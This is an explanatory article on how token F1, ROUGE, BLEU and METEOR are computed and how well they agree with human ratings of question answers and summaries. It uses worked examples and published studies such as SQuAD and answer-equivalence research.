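# Do token F1 and other overlap scores track human judgements of answers and summaries?

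## How are overlap scores computed and checked against people?

In question answering, a system receives a question, often with a passage of text, and returns an answer. In summarisation, it receives a document, such as a news article, and returns a much shorter text. A test set for either task pairs each input with one or more references, which are answers or summaries that people wrote. The system's output is called the candidate.

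People can judge the candidates well, but they are slow and expensive, and a team that changes its system daily cannot hire raters for every change. Most teams therefore compute an overlap score, a number based only on the words, or short runs of words, that the candidate and reference share. The usual overlap score is token F1 for answers and ROUGE for summaries. Teams that use these scores assume that a candidate that shares more words with a good reference is generally better. Researchers check this assumption by collecting human ratings for a sample of outputs and measuring how closely the scores follow them.

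A token here is a word or word-like unit that software splits a text into before comparing it. Language models also work on tokens, but those are often fragments of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "heavy rain fell overnight" contains four unigrams, three bigrams and two trigrams.

### Token F1 step by step

The version of token F1 in general use comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text. A system answers by copying a span from the passage, a format known as extractive question answering. The researchers saw it as a benefit of this format that spans are easier to score than free-form answers.

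They reported two measures. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the candidate is identical to a reference after some tidying of both texts, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts the official scoring script, which computes token F1 as follows:

1. Put both texts in lower case, delete all punctuation, delete the words "a", "an" and "the", and close up the spaces.
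2. Split each text at the spaces. The pieces are the tokens.
3. Count the shared tokens. Their order is irrelevant. If a token occurs three times in one text and once in the other, it counts once.
4. Divide the shared count by the number of tokens in the candidate to get precision, and by the number of tokens in the reference to get recall.
5. Take the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the texts share nothing, the score is 0.
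6. Repeat for every reference and keep the highest score.
7. Average over all questions and multiply by 100. A question that the system left unanswered scores 0.

The formula in step 5 simplifies. Write s for the number of shared tokens, c for the number in the candidate and r for the number in the reference. Precision is s/c and recall is s/r. Twice their product is 2s²/(cr), their sum is s(c + r)/(cr), and dividing one by the other leaves

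F1 = 2s / (c + r).

Token F1 is thus twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two texts.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD. The question is what, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference answer is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain". They share one token, and the candidate has one token while the reference has two. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. Exact match (EM) is 0. The candidate is wrong, since the passage describes the rain as infrequent.

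F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall to keep a system from scoring well by copying out a whole passage that contains the answer. If a system copies 100 words that include a two-word reference, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.02. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so the F1 is 0.04.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured human performance. Each question in their test set had at least three human answers, so they scored the second against the others as if a system had produced it. This gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, compared with 40.4 and 51.0 for their best system at the time. People who had read the same passage and were mostly right therefore lost 13 points of F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed the mismatches mainly to phrases that one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement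 of the monsoon trough". After "the" is removed, those answers have two and four tokens and share two, which gives an F1 of 0.67, the same as "rain" against "infrequent rain". The human scores are also a little low for comparison with systems, because holding out one answer leaves fewer references to match. The script keeps the best match, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it.

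The method is older than SQuAD. *A Sys Called Qanda*, by Breck, Burger and colleagues, describes a system that a group at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, entered in the 1999 question-answering track of TREC, an annual evaluation of text retrieval. Its last section describes a way to mark such systems automatically. The group stemmed the words (reduced them to their roots), dropped very common words, computed precision and recall against a human answer key, and kept whichever wording in the key gave the best F measure. To compare the scores with the verdicts of TREC's judges, they used recall alone, because the contest's length limits made all responses about equally long. Recall correlated with the judges' right-or-wrong verdicts at 0.84. The paper calls this result preliminary, and it probably makes the method look better than it is, since the annotator who wrote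 the key had consulted the systems' responses while writing it.

### ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR

Chin-Yew Lin introduced the corresponding scores for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is a family of scores that count units shared by a machine's summary and human ones. Three of these scores appear in most later work. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

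Suppose the reference is "police arrested protesters". In their F1 versions, the three scores treat two invented candidates quite differently:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| protesters arrested police | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| police have arrested several protesters | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

ROUGE-1 doesn't account for word order, so the candidate that reverses the meaning gets a perfect score. ROUGE-L is higher when the words are in the correct order. ROUGE-2 is zero for both candidates, in the second case because the added words break up both of the reference's bigrams.

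BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) describes both and tests them on answers. BLEU is based on precision. For each n-gram length from 1 up to a chosen maximum, it calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, then combines these shares with a geometric mean. BLEU-1 uses only single words, while BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four. Precision alone would favour very short candidates, so BLEU also includes a brevity penalty. METEOR aligns the words of the two texts one by one, matching identical words, words with the same stem, and synonyms. It then combines precision and recall, giving more weight to recall.

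| Score | What it compares | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| EM | The whole text after normalisation | 1 if identical to a reference, otherwise 0 |
| Token F1 | Tokens in any order | 2 × shared / (candidate + reference) |
| Token recall | Tokens in any order | shared / reference |
| ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 | Single words, or bigrams | As token recall or token F1, with n-grams as the unit |
| ROUGE-L | Longest common subsequence | As token recall or token F1, with the subsequence's length as the shared count |
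| BLEU | n-grams of several lengths | Geometric mean of the precisions, times a brevity penalty |
| METEOR | Words, stems and synonyms | Precision and recall combined, with more weight on recall |

As the table suggests, the F1 version of ROUGE-1 is token F1 applied to summaries. The two otherwise differ only in how the text is cleaned up before scoring. SQuAD's script deletes articles, while ROUGE software normally keeps them and offers stemming as an option. The script also deletes apostrophes and joins the text on either side, whereas ROUGE software usually replaces them with spaces. On short answers, this can determine the score. Bulian and colleagues list a question with the reference "Napoleon's" and the candidate "Napoleon". The script turns the reference into "napoleons", which doesn't match the candidate, so the score is 0. Splitting at the apostrophe would leave "napoleon" and "s",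 and the score would be 0.67.

Authors also define ROUGE differently. Chen and colleagues describe it as an F-measure, while *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which reports BLEU, ROUGE and token F1, defines it as recall-oriented. The choice matters whenever summaries differ in length, because adding words to a summary can raise its recall but never lower it, while F1 penalizes every added word that has no match in the reference.

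### Measuring agreement with human ratings

To test any of these scores, researchers need a set of outputs that people have rated. The raters may give a yes or no, as in TREC, or a mark on a scale. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked raters to mark from 1 to 5 how closely a candidate captured the information in the reference. Researchers commonly use three correlation coefficients to compare such ratings with an automatic score. All three run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

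Pearson's r measures how close the relation is to a straight line. For scores x and ratings y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Pearson's r is high when outputs with above-average scores also have above-average ratings, by proportionate amounts. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so only the order matters. A score that always put higher-rated answers above lower-rated ones would have a perfect Spearman correlation even if its values were bunched at one end of the scale.

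Kendall's τ works on pairs. Take every possible pair of outputs and call a pair concordant if the score and the raters put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. For n outputs,

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (n(n − 1)/2).

When ratings are yes or no, many pairs are tied. Ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement, so the plain formula cannot reach 1. Adjusted versions correct for this.

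Different correlation coefficients are not interchangeable. On the same set of rated answers, Chen and colleagues found that METEOR had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the ratings and a Kendall correlation of 0.61. A reader who saw those figures in separate papers might conclude that they came from two different metrics, one clearly better than the other.

Raters also disagree with each other, and we can hardly expect a score to match one rater more closely than a second rater would. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, but this share can be high by chance when one verdict is common. If two raters each accept 80% of answers at random, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's κ subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. In this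 example, an observed agreement of 92% would give a κ of (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. Krippendorff's α also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. When Bulian and colleagues asked raters whether a candidate was at least as good as the reference, two randomly chosen ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time and α was 0.84, above the 0.8 that researchers usually require. This suggests that people judge short answers fairly consistently.

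Chen and colleagues report both κ and Pearson's r for their two annotators, who were also authors of the paper. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, κ was 0.75 and Pearson's r was 0.95. The figures probably differ because κ in its basic form counts a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement, while Pearson's r treats them as close.

Chen and colleagues and Bulian and colleagues both removed candidates that exactly matched a reference before they collected ratings, and this choice affects every later figure. Any overlap score gives exact matches full marks, and nearly any rater would too, so including them raises the correlation. The remaining candidates show how the score behaves when there is no exact match.

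### Single answers and whole systems

Instance-level correlation compares scores and ratings for individual answers or summaries, and shows whether the score can pick out good outputs. System-level correlation compares each system's average score and average rating over the whole test set, and shows whether the score can rank systems. A score can rank systems well but sort individual answers badly. For example, suppose two systems, X and Y, each answer four questions, and a person marks every answer right (1) or wrong (0).

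| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, human mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| System X, token F1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| System Y, human mark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| System Y, token F1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.525 |

Y does better than X on average, both in people's judgements and in F1. We can also pair each right answer with each wrong answer from the same system. X has two of each, which makes four pairs, and F1 scores the right answer higher in two of them (0.2 and 0.4 are both above 0.1 but below 0.5). Y has three right answers and one wrong one, which makes three pairs, and F1 orders none of them correctly because the wrong answer has the highest score of all. F1 therefore orders 2 of the 7 pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Pearson's r across all eight answers is about −0.08.

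Averaging over many answers can make an unreliable score useful for comparing systems, because errors on single answers cancel out if they affect every system about equally. Errors that depend on a system's style do not cancel, so a system that usually answers in full sentences loses F1 on question after question compared with one that answers in single words. A longer test set only makes this unfair result look more certain.

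An instance-level correlation may draw on thousands of rated answers, whereas a system-level correlation has only one data point per system. With two systems, as here, it can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. In summarisation research, some studies pool all summaries into one instance-level correlation, so differences between systems and between documents affect the result. Others compute a correlation across systems for each document and then average over documents.

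*How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, an early paper by Breck, Burger and colleagues in the MITRE group, turned the group's recall measure into a program called Qaviar, which marked a response as correct if its recall passed a threshold. They ran it on 37,927 responses that TREC's judges had already marked, and it agreed with the judges on 93% to 95% of them. However, the judges had rejected 32,159 of the responses, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 85% of the time. (The paper puts this baseline at 78%, which does not fit its own counts.) Qaviar's acceptance rates are a better guide. At a threshold of 0.25, it accepted 93.6% of the responses the judges had accepted and 6.6% of those they had rejected.

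At the system level, Breck and colleagues used Qaviar to rank all 41 submitted runs and compared the result with the official ranking, which was based on three judges per question. Kendall's τ was 0.920, compared with an average of 0.956 for rankings based on a single judge. Of the 820 pairs of runs, Qaviar ordered about 33 differently from the official ranking, and a single judge about 18. For choosing between systems, word recall against a good key was nearly as reliable as a single judge. The conditions favoured Qaviar, because the answers were short and factual, their length was limited, and the key drew on responses the judges had already accepted.

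### The scores in current use

New research on language models still routinely uses token F1. In *BOS Summary*, a paper on how models attend to the first token of their input, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested their method on QuAC, a set of conversational questions whose answers are spans of text. They used token F1 and exact match (EM), which they call the standard evaluation for QuAC. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the two scores moved in opposite directions when the prompt changed from a direct question to a request for step-by-step reasoning. One fell from 51.6 to 42.7 and the other rose from 17.3 to 19.2. The higher score must be token F1, regardless of the table's column headings, because an answer that matches exactly also has an F1 of 1, so average EM can never exceed average F1. On that reading, F1 fell by about nine points with reasoning and EM rose by about two,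 although the rise is little more than one standard deviation.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a technical guide to building systems on language models, Roitman (2026) rates common measures by their correlation with human judgement. For extractive question answering, he rates token F1 "High" and exact match "Very high", and for summarisation he rates ROUGE "Medium". Roitman gives no figures for these ratings and doesn't specify whether they apply to single outputs or whole systems. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared token F1 with human verdicts on single answers that language models wrote to extractive questions. They converted token F1 to right or wrong at a cut-off of 0.5 and found an average Pearson correlation of only 0.40.

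## What mistakes does token overlap make?

The correlation of only 0.40 that Ho and colleagues found implies that token F1 often gives right answers low scores, wrong answers high scores, or both. Both kinds of error, and their sizes, follow from the formula F1 = 2s / (c + r), where s is the number of shared tokens and c and r are the lengths of the candidate and the reference.

### Right answers with extra words

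Suppose the reference has m tokens and a candidate of n tokens contains all of them. Then s = m, and

F1 = 2m / (m + n).

The score depends only on the two lengths, so it is the same whether the extra words explain the answer, repeat the question or are off topic.

The question about the weather in Southern California has the reference answer "infrequent rain". A system might reply, "Besides its many sunny days, Southern California typically has infrequent rain, because the region has a warm and mostly dry Mediterranean climate." Without its articles, this reply has 20 tokens, so its F1 is 4/22, or 0.18, while the wrong answer "rain" gets 0.67.

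When an answer of n words contains every word of an m-word reference, its F1 is 2m/(m + n), which is below 0.5 when n > 3m. Any correct answer more than three times as long as the reference therefore fails the 0.5 cut-off that Ho and colleagues used. An answer can add two words to a one-word reference and still pass, or twenty words to a ten-word reference. Exact match allows no extra words. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a paper on recall failures in language models, gives this as the reason its exact-match scores are lower than the accuracy it gets from a judge.

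### Wrong answers with one wrong word

Now suppose that the candidate and the reference both have m tokens and differ in one, and that this one token makes the answer wrong. Then s = m − 1, and

F1 = 2(m − 1) / 2m = (m − 1) / m.

The penalty for the fatal word is 1/m, so it shrinks as answers get longer.

| Tokens in the reference | F1 of a right answer 20 tokens long | F1 of a wrong answer with one token changed |
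|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Comparing the two formulas shows that F1 ranks the wrong answer above the right one when the right answer is longer than m(m + 1)/(m − 1) tokens, where m is the number of tokens in the reference. For a reference of two or three tokens, the limit is six. For a reference of ten tokens, it is just over twelve, so three extra words are enough to make the right answer score lower.

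One-word errors are common in practice. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compares token F1 with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 pairs of answers and references, to choose a reward for training. The wrong answers with an F1 of 0.67 include "June 16, 1909", where the reference is "June 16, 1911", and "Laurel McGraw Wagner", where the reference is "Lauren McGraw Wagner". If F1 were the reward, an agent would receive two thirds of the maximum for giving the wrong birthday.

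Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, make the same argument for texts of any length. If two texts share a long passage and differ only in a short stretch, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and similar scores approach 1 as the shared passage grows, however wrong the short stretch is. They studied edits to documents, where most of the text is supposed to stay the same. They cite an earlier benchmark on updating texts with new facts, in which a baseline that copied the old text unchanged still had a ROUGE score of 77.4 out of 100.

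### Real answers, rescored

The next table lists published pairs in which F1 and human judgement disagree. Most come from Bulian and colleagues, "tip A" comes from Chen and colleagues, and the date and the last two rows come from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*. Some of the published scores don't follow SQuAD's rules, so the table also gives the score under the script that Hugging Face hosts.

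| Reference | Candidate | Is the candidate right? | Published F1 | F1 under SQuAD's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | No | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| tip B | tip A | No | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | No | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | Yes | 0.14 | 0.17 |
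| women | Queen Bees | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | Yes | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 56000 | 56,000 | Yes | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first pair concerns a conjecture about classes of computational problems. The script turns "co-NP" into the single token "conp", so the two texts have six tokens each and share five. The score is 5/6, which matches the formula for one wrong token, although the candidate states a different conjecture.

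ROPES is a set of questions about cause and effect that usually offer two possible answers. When the correct answer is "Tip B", the wrong answer "Tip A" gets an F1 of 2/3, because the scoring script puts the text in lower case and then deletes "a" as an article, leaving "tip" to compare with "tip b". If the script kept articles, the wrong answer would score 0.5. Deleting articles also makes "vitamin" an exact match for "vitamin A".

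The published score of 0.14 for the Warsaw pair counts both instances of "the" in the candidate. Deleting them shortens the candidate from 13 tokens to 11 and raises the score to 2/12, or about 0.17. The change is small, but such differences make scores from separate papers harder to compare.

Scores for numbers depend even more on the cleaning rules. SQuAD's script deletes the comma in "56,000", so "56,000" and "56000" match exactly. The published score of 0 for this pair suggests that the software used splits the number at the comma. SQuAD's script also deletes decimal points and minus signs, so it counts "14 m" as an exact match for "1.4 m", and "5" for "-5". No cleaning rule of this sort would match "50–140 cm" with "0.5–1.4 m", which are the same range in different units.

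Overlap scores also depend on how text is split into tokens. For questions in several languages, *On the Tip of the Tongue* uses a script that splits Chinese and Japanese into single characters. According to the paper, F1 in those languages is therefore not comparable with F1 in the others. A name that counts as one token in English may count as three in Chinese, so one wrong character would lower the score by a third, whereas misspelling the English name would reduce it to zero.

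### What the formula leaves out

Token F1 compares the words in the candidate and the reference but doesn't account for their meaning. "Second" therefore scores 0 against the reference "2", and "Autocrat" scores 0 against "one person" for a question about who makes decisions in an autocracy.

Token F1 also doesn't take the question as an input. "Secondary school" is as good an answer as "secondary school teachers" only because the question asks what types of teachers are retiring the most. Bulian and colleagues also list the question of whether Tesla graduated from university, where the reference is "no" and the candidate is "He never graduated from the university". People recognise at once that these are the same answer, but the F1 is 0.

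Sometimes comparing the candidate answer with the reference is not enough, because the deciding information is in the passage. Tesla predicted that "Queen Bees" would run humanity's future, and only the passage makes clear that he meant women. Chen and colleagues give a similar case from NarrativeQA, where the question is who comes to pick up a package. The reference is "drug dealers" and the candidate is "two men", and the passage shows that the two men are drug dealers. Annotators gave the answer 5 out of 5, while ROUGE-L and METEOR gave it 0. A list of synonyms wouldn't help, because "two men" and "drug dealers" are not synonyms.

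Token F1 also ignores word order. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* gives an example in which the reference is 2ℤ, the even integers, and the candidate is ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2. The published F1 is 1.00 even though these are different objects, presumably because the software split both expressions into the same tokens.

### Equal weights and symmetry

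Token F1 gives every token the same weight, but people care much more about some words than others. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) takes its rules for judging answers from quiz competitions, which have decades of practice in settling disputes. In one example, the correct answer is Joseph Robinette Biden. A player must give at least "Biden", and "Robinette" alone is not enough. Token F1 gives both one-word answers the same score against the full name, 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5.

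Li and colleagues also give the example of a question asking who was president of the United States in 2023, where "Joseph Biden" is right and the reference is "Joe Biden". When the question asks for the date he took office and the reference is "Jan 20, 2021", they count "2021" as wrong. Both answers have an F1 of 0.5, so no cut-off can accept the first and reject the second. They conclude that the overlap required should depend on the type of question, with strict matching for dates and looser matching for names.

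F1 is also symmetric, since swapping c and r leaves 2s / (c + r) unchanged, but human judgement is not. If the reference is "infrequent rain", the candidate "rain" leaves out something essential. If the reference is "rain", the candidate "infrequent rain" improves on it. F1 is 0.67 in both cases. To allow for this difference, Bulian and colleagues define answer equivalence so that a candidate that adds relevant information still passes. Their raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as a cause of acquired immunodeficiency where the reference was only "HIV/AIDS". Under SQuAD's rules, that answer's F1 is 2/7, or 0.29.

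If an answer of c tokens shares s tokens with a reference of r tokens, its F1 is 2s / (c + r). Adding k tokens, of which j match reference tokens not already matched, changes the score to 2(s + j) / (c + k + r). This is higher than the old score only if j/k is greater than half the old F1. For an answer with an F1 of 0.8, any addition in which fewer than 40% of the tokens are new matches lowers the score. Once an answer contains the whole reference, every further token lowers its score, whether it adds useful detail or padding.

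Token recall doesn't penalize extra words, so it would give the long answer about Warsaw full marks. But it would also give full marks to an answer that names the right person and then a wrong one.

### The number of references

Many of these low scores would rise if the test set included the right extra reference. The script keeps the highest score across the references, so listing "Queen Bees" beside "women" would raise that answer's score from 0 to 1. *On the Tip of the Tongue* scores each answer against the reference and all its listed aliases. The same system can have a higher F1 on one test set than on another only because the first lists more wordings. Bulian and colleagues measured this effect on SQuAD.

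To help, the references must also differ from each other. The question about the package had two references, "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and neither shares a word with the answer "two men". Even a longer list will miss some right answers, because people can phrase an answer in more ways than annotators will write down.

Extra references can raise an answer's score but never lower it. In test sets with many references, fewer correct answers therefore get low scores, but wrong answers such as "June 16, 1909" still get high ones.

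### The same errors in summaries

*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) lists three faults of BLEU and ROUGE: they give high scores to texts with the opposite meaning, low scores to paraphrases, and high scores to scrambled text. To illustrate the first two, suppose the reference summary is "The court ruled that the city must pay the union for unpaid overtime." Adding "not" after "must" reverses the meaning but keeps every word of the reference, so the score stays high. "Judges told local officials to compensate the union for extra hours worked without wages" keeps the meaning but scores low, because it shares only "the", "union" and "for" with the reference.

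| Candidate | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court ruled that the city must not pay the union for unpaid overtime. | No | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| The court ruled that the union must pay the city for unpaid overtime. | No | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Judges ordered the city to give the union its overtime money. | Yes | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

These scores are F1 versions with articles kept, as is usual for ROUGE. The two false summaries score at least twice as high as the accurate one on every measure. Swapping the city and the union lowers ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, but the drop is smaller in longer summaries. If the swapped sentence were part of a summary four times as long that otherwise matched the reference, both scores would be 0.96.

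Overlap scores therefore vary in how sensitive they are to word order. In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026) swapped neighbouring words at regular intervals in summaries of company reports and counted how often the original scored higher than the altered copy. ROUGE-2 was higher for the original every time and ROUGE-L 97.8% of the time, while ROUGE-1 never changed. But the test counts any drop in score as a success, even one of 0.001. It does not show that ROUGE-2 would score a summary with swapped roles below an accurate paraphrase, and ROUGE-2 fails to do so in the invented example.

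The usual version of ROUGE-L also ignores sentence order in summaries of several sentences. It looks for matches to each reference sentence anywhere in the candidate, so a summary that puts the verdict before the crime scores the same as one with the same sentences in the right order. *OrderSum* (2025) points out that pyrouge, the library commonly used in earlier studies, computes only this version.

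In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of human-written film summaries by replacing a few words. ROUGE-L fell from 100 to 81.6. Summaries of the same films that the smaller model GPT-4o-mini wrote in its own words had an average ROUGE-L of 12.7. Yet by the researchers' own fact-checking measure, about 81% of the statements in GPT-4o-mini's summaries were accurate, compared with about 41% in the corrupted ones. The comparison is extreme, because real systems don't start from a copy of the reference, but it shows that ROUGE-L depends much more on wording than on factual accuracy.

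Legal texts give a similar result. *LexFlip* (2026) tests edits that reverse the meaning of a law, for example by deleting the French negation "ne … pas". One of its measures is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in both combined. Reversing the meaning lowered this index only 8% as much as substituting an unrelated statute did. Overlap scores do little better than chance at choosing between two texts that differ in one decisive word, as the section on learned metrics describes.

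Extra length can lower the scores of summaries too. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) rebuilt summaries one sentence at a time. The researchers expected scores to rise as the summaries became more complete, but ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR fell, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.65. They suspect that the scores favour short openings that overlap the reference. This fits the rule above that a new sentence lowers F1 unless enough of its words are new matches.

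### The missing source article

A summary should be true to the article, but ROUGE only compares it with a reference summary. Suppose a system adds "The city will appeal" to its summary of a court case, and the reference doesn't mention an appeal. The added sentence has the same effect on the score whether the article says the city will appeal, says it won't, or doesn't say.

Such errors were frequent in the systems of the late 2010s. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports that 60 of 200 summaries contained factual inconsistencies when checked by hand against their articles. According to *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), most errors of this kind were wrong names, numbers and pronouns, while negation errors were less common. A wrong name or number is often a single token, and overlap scores fall least when only one token is wrong.

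The reference can also contain things that the article does not. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes this problem in XSum, a set of news articles in which the first sentence is used as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The first sentence often gives details, such as a person's first name, that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A system that uses only the text it was given will miss those words and score lower than one that guesses the name correctly.

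Wang and colleagues propose checking a summary against its article by generating questions from the summary, answering each one from the summary and again from the article, and comparing the two answers. In one example, a summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. When asked who scored his first try, the question-answering model returns "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. This mismatch exposes the error without a reference summary. The method compares answers by token F1, which correctly gives 0 to two names with no word in common but would give 0.5 to a wrong person with the right surname.

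## How well does F1 match people on answers copied from a passage?

Token F1 should suit extractive question answering better than most tasks, because the reference and the candidate come from the same passage and so seldom use different words for the same thing. Rajpurkar and colleagues told the crowdworkers who supplied SQuAD's extra references to pick the shortest span that answered the question, and a system trained on SQuAD learns to pick similar spans. Slightly over half of SQuAD's answers are dates, numbers or names, which are hard to reword.

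Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested how well F1 matches human judgements, mostly on systems that copy a span from the passage and are now several generations old. The agreement they found is close to the best that can be expected of F1.

### Human ratings of SQuAD answers

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions. Each rater saw the question, the passage, one reference and one candidate, and answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

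1. Is the candidate a completely different answer? If yes, the rating ends here.
2. Would the candidate tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without losing anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous? If yes, the rating ends here.
3. Does the candidate leave out important information?
4. Does the candidate add misleading or excessive information?

A candidate is equivalent to the reference if the rater answers no to question 1 and yes to question 2. Questions 3 and 4 only record why a candidate was not equivalent. In early rounds, question 2 just asked whether the candidate could replace the reference. Raters were often unsure which differences mattered, so the researchers added the criteria to the question.

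To get candidate answers to SQuAD's training questions, the researchers trained five copies of Albert, a pretrained language model, each on 80% of the data, and had each copy answer the questions it had not seen. This gave 9,090 candidates with one rating each. For the development questions, which SQuAD keeps apart from training, they used three systems. At the time, Luke was first on the SQuAD leaderboard, XLNet was second, and BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, was 52nd. Most development questions have three references, and raters compared a candidate with each one separately. This produced 14,170 ratings of 8,565 candidate-reference pairs.

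The raters' agreement was high (Krippendorff's α = 0.84). Of the pairs with several ratings, more than 88% had unanimous ratings, and the researchers settled the rest by majority vote.

None of these candidates exactly matched a reference, yet 55% of the ratings were "equivalent". The share was 70% for the training questions and about 46% for the development questions, the latter inferred from the published figures. Exact match (EM) scores all of these candidates 0, so it was wrong about roughly half of them.

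### F1 on single answers

Bulian and colleagues divided the development-question pairs into two parts, which they call dev and test. Spearman's ρ between F1 and the ratings was 0.72 on dev and 0.69 on test. They also turned F1 into a yes-or-no score by accepting every candidate above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, F1 agreed with the raters about 76% of the time on both parts. Rejecting every candidate would have been right 54% to 55% of the time, and two raters agreed with each other 92% of the time, so F1 was somewhat more than halfway between those rates.

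The result also depends on whose answers F1 is scoring:

| System | Ratings that were "equivalent" | Accuracy of the better blind guess | Accuracy of F1 with a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 38.8% | 61.2% | 79.3% |
| XLNet | 55.7% | 55.7% | 77.3% |
| Luke | 58.9% | 58.9% | 74.6% |

The blind guess rejects every answer from BiDAF and accepts every answer from XLNet and Luke. F1 was least accurate on the best system's answers, probably because a cut-off of 0.5 errs mostly by rejecting right answers, and a better system gives more right answers that can be rejected.

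The effect of moving the cut-off supports this explanation. The cut-off that worked best on the training ratings was 0.2, and using it raised accuracy to between 82% and 85%. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the verdict only for candidates with scores in between, so the rise in accuracy means that more of those candidates were right than wrong.

A cut-off of 0.2 is very lenient. If a candidate of c tokens and a reference of r tokens share a single token, F1 is 2/(c + r), which is above 0.2 whenever they have fewer than ten tokens in total. Most SQuAD answers are only a few words long, so this rule accepts almost any candidate that shares a word with the reference.

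Bulian and colleagues also tested F1 in a task that depends on judging single answers. The task is to find the shortest list of answers a system can return while still including a right one 90% of the time. Developers set the length of the list using the system's earlier answers, so they need to know which of those were right. When only SQuAD's reference answers counted as right, a system called Luke had to return 11.3 answers per question on average. When answers accepted by human raters also counted, the average fell to 4.3. With F1 in place of the raters, and a correction for its false acceptances, the average was 6.9, so F1 achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction that human ratings did.

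### The false impression of gradual correctness

F1 runs from 0 to 1, but Bulian and colleagues argue that an answer that scores 0.6 should not be read as twice as good as one that scores 0.3. They plotted a histogram of F1 scores and coloured each bar by the human verdicts. Most candidate answers with an F1 of 0 were not equivalent to the reference, and nearly all the completely different answers were in this group. The great majority of equivalent candidates had an F1 above 0. But among candidates that shared at least one word with the reference, the proportion that were equivalent did not rise steadily with the score.

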